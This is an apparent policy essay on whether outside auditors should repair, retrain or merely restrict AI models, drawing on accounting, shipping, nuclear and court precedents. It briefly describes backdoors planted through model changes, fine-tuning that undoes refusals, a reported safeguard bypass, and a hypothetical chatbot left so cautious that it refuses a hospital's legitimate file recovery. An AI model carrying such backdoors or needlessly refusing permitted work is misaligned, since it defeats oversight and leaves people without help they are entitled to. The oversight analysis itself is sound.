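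### The case for strong powers

People who want auditors to have stronger powers can point out that harmful AI systems usually keep running. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, used two language models to classify 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of them, and in 972 of those (80%), nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm.

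In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put the means in place. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority rather than the technology. For example, US courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics documented its errors, because no institution existed to review or suspend it.

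These figures support giving somebody more authority, but not necessarily an auditor. They are also less reliable than they look, because the two language models gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases before Perez resolved the differences. The pattern was reversed for autonomous agents, where authority was missing in only 5 of 35 cases and the technical means to stop the agent were missing in the other 30. A new legal right would do little to help an auditor in those 30 cases.

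Developers may also choose cosmetic fixes. A company that learns which 300 requests an auditor used could train its filter to block those and little else. Perez gives the example of Apple, which a US court ordered to let app makers link to outside payment options. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen that the court found was meant to deter users. The court held Apple in contempt and banned the commission. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy, and the US Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case. An AI developer that controlled its own repair could delay for just as long.

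The people harmed often have no quick way to make the developer act. For example, a chatbot might help a criminal lock the files of a hospital that was never the developer's customer. The hospital could sue, but a court might take years. In the EU, someone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but Perez notes that the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

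These are good arguments for letting an outsider re-test a repair and, in urgent cases, restrict the model, but not for having the same outsider do the repair. The case for outside repair is strongest when the developer has repeatedly failed to fix the model or can't fix it, for example because the company is bankrupt while its model still runs in hospitals.

### The right to repair

The best-known call for a right to repair AI comes from Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and former leader of Twitter's work on machine learning ethics. In *Your right to repair AI systems*, Chowdhury (2024) compares AI users to farmers who fought for the right to repair their AI-powered tractors. According to TED's summary, she proposes letting everyone report problems, patch updates, or even retrain AI for their specific uses.

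Chowdhury would therefore empower users, including people with no technical training, to adapt AI to their own needs, rather than empower auditors in particular. She doesn't propose letting an outsider change a model for everyone else. The difference matters because a farmer who repairs a tractor badly has one bad tractor, while somebody who badly retrained the model behind ChatGPT would affect hundreds of millions of people.

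Her proposal fits best where a user has a separate copy or a customised version of a model. A school could retrain its tutoring program to stop it giving away answers, without affecting any other school. But giving everyone the right to retrain models would also help people who want to remove guardrails, since a small amount of training can undo a model's refusals. A developer that hosts customised versions would still need to test them and refuse some changes.

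Chowdhury has asked for something more modest for auditors. In an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, she called for legal protection for third-party assessors and ethical hackers, who risk legal trouble for testing systems without permission. She also described a study in which model evaluators wanted secure access to models, data to test them with, information about how people used them, and freedom to choose their own measures. She found it concerning that none of those she interviewed asked directly for the model's data or code.

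*AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023), by two IBM researchers, comes closest to directly proposing that auditors modify models. It describes an "AI model inspector" that works much like a garage. A user hands over a model, and the inspector tests it, fine-tunes or retrains it if necessary, tests it again with the same checklist, and returns it. The user requests this service, so the inspector has no power over an unwilling developer. There seems to be no published proposal that would let a safety auditor retrain a developer's live model against the developer's wishes.

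### The self-review threat

The inspector that Chen and Das describe would judge its own repair. Accountants call this a self-review threat, which their international ethics code defines as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate their own or their firm's earlier judgement or work when they rely on it in a new task. An auditor that had spent three weeks retraining a chatbot would be embarrassed to report that the chatbot still wrote ransomware. It might also repeat a mistake, for example by testing only the languages it had thought of during the repair.

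For listed companies and other clients of public interest, the code bars an audit firm from providing any other service that might create this threat to its audit. The firm may still advise on matters that arise during the audit, as long as it doesn't take over management's decisions. For smaller clients, a safeguard such as a review by someone who wasn't involved in the work may be enough. Applied to AI, these rules would let an auditor recommend a better filter but not build one and then certify it.

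US law sets a similar limit on financial auditors. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, bars accounting firms from selling nine kinds of service to the listed companies they audit. One is the design and implementation of financial information systems, which is probably the closest match to retraining a model. Even a firm that is very good at building such systems would then have to audit the figures they produced.

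Developers have the same problem. If OpenAI repairs a model and declares it safe, it is also judging its own work, and it has more money at stake than an auditor would. The threat is therefore a reason to have somebody else check the repair, whoever makes it, rather than a reason to prefer repairs by developers. Desai applies the same principle to guardrails and would leave decisions about corrective action and release restrictions to the developer.

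The threat arises even if the auditor only specifies the training examples and the developer runs the training, because a failure would still reflect badly on the auditor. An auditor can largely avoid this by specifying the result it wants, such as no more than one failure in 10,000 attempts, and letting the developer decide how to achieve it.

### Other objections to auditor repairs

Most auditors don't have the staff or computing power to retrain a frontier model. Small repairs are more feasible, because fine-tuning sometimes needs only a few hundred examples and the developer could supply the computers. Knowing when a repair is complete is harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that even "patching" an AI model is hard to define, and that some formal definitions have failed to guarantee that the fault is gone. The developer's engineers face this problem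 too, but they know how they trained the model.

Permission to change a live model would also create a security risk. A dishonest auditor, or a thief with an auditor's password, could add a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary tests would probably miss it. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its computers, requiring two people to approve each change, and running the auditor's training examples itself. But then the developer's staff would be doing the repair, and the auditor would only have the right to specify the fix.

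A badly judged intervention can harm people who depend on the model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for six months. Perez cites research showing that deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and reports that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Hospitals and shops could suffer similarly if an auditor suddenly changed or withdrew a model. But leaving a dangerous fault in place also harms people, and an auditor could start with a small restriction. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and auditors could have the same duty.

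If an auditor repaired a model, it would be less clear who was responsible for it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The auditor could then take on many of the developer's legal duties once these come into force. Perez warns that this rule can move the duty to act to a company that is less able to stop the system. A contract could make the developer cover the auditor's losses, but an auditor with no liability would have less reason to be careful. A better compromise might be to make the auditor pay only for its own negligence, up to the limit of its insurance.

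The last objection is that private auditors aren't accountable to voters. A nonprofit or consulting firm with the power to retrain ChatGPT could change what hundreds of millions of people read about politics, medicine or religion. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The company would have at least as strong a complaint against a private auditor. Legislatures do delegate power to private bodies, but usually with licences, limits and a right of appeal. Ship inspection is one of the oldest examples.

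### What other inspectors may do

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, are private organisations that inspect ships and write technical rules for them. If a surveyor finds a cracked hull plate, the society can set a deadline for the repair and suspend or withdraw the ship's class if the owner misses it. A shipyard makes the repair, and the surveyor checks it.

Withdrawing a ship's class certificate is an effective penalty because a ship without one has trouble getting insurance and usually can't trade legally between countries. An AI developer would lose much less if an auditor withdrew its certificate, since no law requires one and customers might not notice. Insurers or governments would first have to give developers a reason to need certificates, for example by refusing to insure or buy models without one.

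The societies also have a familiar weakness, which is that shipowners choose and pay them. The leading societies have agreed not to accept a ship from one another until its owner has dealt with any overdue repairs, so that owners can't escape a repair by changing societies. AI auditors could easily copy this rule.

Classification societies can also face liability without repairing anything. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999, and in 2012 France's highest court upheld the conviction of RINA, the society that had certified it. But after the Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, US courts rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping. An AI auditor working in several countries should expect similar uncertainty about its liability.

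Nuclear plant inspectors are a closer comparison with embedded evaluators. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, stations inspectors at every operating plant. They can walk around the site, read its records and question its staff, but they don't operate or repair the reactor. If they find a serious problem, the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

Even that power is useful only if officials are willing to use it. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its operator could look for cracks, but the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors had been on site throughout. An embedded evaluator could likewise see warning signs at an AI company for months without anybody acting on them.

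Court-appointed experts have come closer to this kind of work in software. A 2002 court judgment required Microsoft to publish information that rivals needed to make their programs work with Windows. A committee of three software experts with access to Microsoft's source code helped enforce it. The committee tested Microsoft's technical documents and reported errors, but Microsoft made the corrections, and the experts never rewrote Windows. The arrangement was thorough but slow, and lasted until 2011.

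Courts sometimes let an outsider carry out the repair. In 2006, a federal judge put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons because the state had failed for years to provide adequate care. The receiver answered to the judge, who had first tried less drastic orders. This may be the best model for a developer that can't or won't repair a dangerous system, although a receiver takes over management rather than auditing it.

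### Three compromises

One compromise is to have different teams repair and audit the model. A specialist team could make the repairs inside the developer, and an auditor with no stake in them would test the result. This would largely solve the problem of auditors reviewing their own work, and it would help developers that lack the right skills. The developer should still decide whether to release the repaired model, because otherwise it would be unclear who was responsible for it. The main obstacle is the shortage of experts. If only four or five firms can do this work, they may end up auditing each other's repairs and may be too lenient.

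The checking auditor should test the repaired model itself, even if it has already approved the training method. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out that the same training recipe can meet the required standard in one run and miss it in another, and proposes publishing how often it misses. The paper also notes that under US guidance on medical devices, if a planned change fails the tests that the manufacturer set in advance, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the change.

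A second compromise is a contractual trigger that requires the developer to restrict or roll back a model when the auditor measures a failure defined in the contract. California already uses a trigger to protect the labelling of AI-generated content. If a provider knows that a customer has modified its licensed AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A clear trigger also addresses a weakness that Perez finds in many laws, which leave the company to judge whether its own system has become dangerous enough to stop.

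The contract should set the trigger high enough to avoid constant false alarms. Suppose a guardrail normally fails against 0.1% of an agreed set of attacks. The auditor runs 1,000 attacks a day, and five or more failures oblige the developer to act. Chance alone would set off this trigger about once every nine months. If the failure rate rose to 1%, the trigger would work on the first day about 97% of the time. Requiring a second test to confirm the result would make false alarms extremely rare, and the two tests together would still catch the worse guardrail about 94% of the time. (These figures assume that the attacks are independent of each other.)

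A trigger could restore an earlier version that has a worse fault, so the developer should be able to choose another restriction that gives at least the same protection. The developer could still break the contract. Large automatic payments for a breach would discourage this, but a company earning billions from a model might prefer to pay.

The third compromise is for a regulator to act on the auditor's finding. The auditor would supply the evidence, officials would decide, the developer would make the repair, and an independent auditor would check it. Perez points out that legal authority and technical ability need not belong to the same body. The FAA followed this pattern with the 737 MAX. Boeing changed the software, and in November 2020 the FAA lifted its grounding order on condition that airlines completed the required work on each aircraft before it flew. The order had set no end date,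 so the aircraft's return depended on evidence that the risk was gone.

An AI regulator could work much faster than that, but acting quickly without good evidence also causes problems. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using that model and Claude Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known. It then trained a filter to block it, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. An auditor's report might have settled part of this dispute, or at least given both sides the same facts.

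### One failure under three designs

Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot writes working ransomware in 2% of attempts made in certain languages. Criminals make 10,000 such attempts a day, so they get 200 working ransomware programs daily. The developer thinks the auditor is exaggerating. The figures in this example are invented.

If the developer is in charge of the repair, it spends three days disputing the finding and one day updating its filter. The new filter stops three-quarters of the harmful programs, and the developer takes ten more days to retrain and test the model. Criminals get 800 programs before the new filter is in place and 500 after.

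If the auditor is in charge, there is no dispute, but its staff need two days to install a similar filter because they don't know the system well. Retraining takes them 20 days, including a check by a second auditor. Criminals get 400 programs before the filter is installed and 1,000 afterwards.

If a regulator is in charge, officials spend three days checking the evidence, then order the developer to block all code requests in the affected languages. Criminals get 600 programs before the order and none afterwards. The developer retrains the model in ten days, and a second auditor approves it before the block ends. Honest customers lose a useful feature for those ten days.

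| | Developer repairs | Auditor repairs | Regulator orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first protection | 4 days | 2 days | 3 days |
| Harmful programs | 1,300 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Independence | Weak, unless an outsider re-tests the model | Good only if a second auditor checks the repair | Good, if officials resist pressure from the company |
| Liability for a bad repair | The developer | The auditor and developer may each blame the other | Mainly the developer |

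The regulator does best here because it stops the harm before anyone repairs the model. It would lose that advantage over the developer if it took more than six and a half days to act. A cooperative developer would do almost as well. Without the three-day dispute, the total under the developer's design falls to 700, and customers keep the feature.

The power to restrict a model is therefore much more urgent than the power to retrain it. If a trigger in the auditor's contract blocked the affected requests within an hour, criminals would get about eight programs. It would then matter much less whether retraining took 10 or 20 days.

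The liability problem arises if the repaired chatbot becomes too cautious and refuses to help a hospital's staff recover their own encrypted files. If the developer made the repair, the hospital knows whom to blame. If the auditor made it, the developer could say that the auditor had damaged its product, and an auditor that is a small nonprofit might be unable to pay damages. If officials ordered the developer to achieve a certain result but let it choose the method, the developer would remain mainly responsible. If they dictated the training data, the developer could reasonably argue that it had only obeyed, and the hospital might get nothing because US law often protects the government from claims over such decisions.

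### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, so an auditor doesn't need a special right to do so, although a licence may restrict some changes. The auditor could also publish a repaired version, but neither the auditor nor the developer could make anyone install it. Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models partly for this reason, and say that only some of their proposals apply to open ones.

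Licences could in theory help developers get users to adopt a repaired model. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces a model licence that lets the licensor update the model electronically and restrict uses that break the licence, and requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version." *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) proposes a framework for changing or revoking AI licences in clear and limited cases. A developer could use this power to withdraw permission to run a version with a dangerous fault.

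But these licences may be hard to enforce. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that AI companies probably hold no copyright in the things they most want to control, and that their terms bind at most the people who deal directly with the companies. Even a valid licence wouldn't stop a criminal, who is unlikely to check for updates. Licences are more likely to influence hospitals, banks and other organisations that want to stay within the law.

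Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company trained the original model, another fine-tuned it, and a third runs it for customers. An auditor that finds a fault should tell all three, because the original developer can correct future versions but only the company running the model can change the copy in use.

Auditors nevertheless have their best case for making repairs when the model is open. A hospital that runs its own copy may have no staff who can retrain it, and the original developer may have no duty to help. The hospital could hire a specialist to do the work, much as Chowdhury wants users to be able to do and as Chen and Das's inspector would. The hospital would choose the repair and bear its consequences, and other users' copies would not change. The hospital should still ask a different auditor to test the result.
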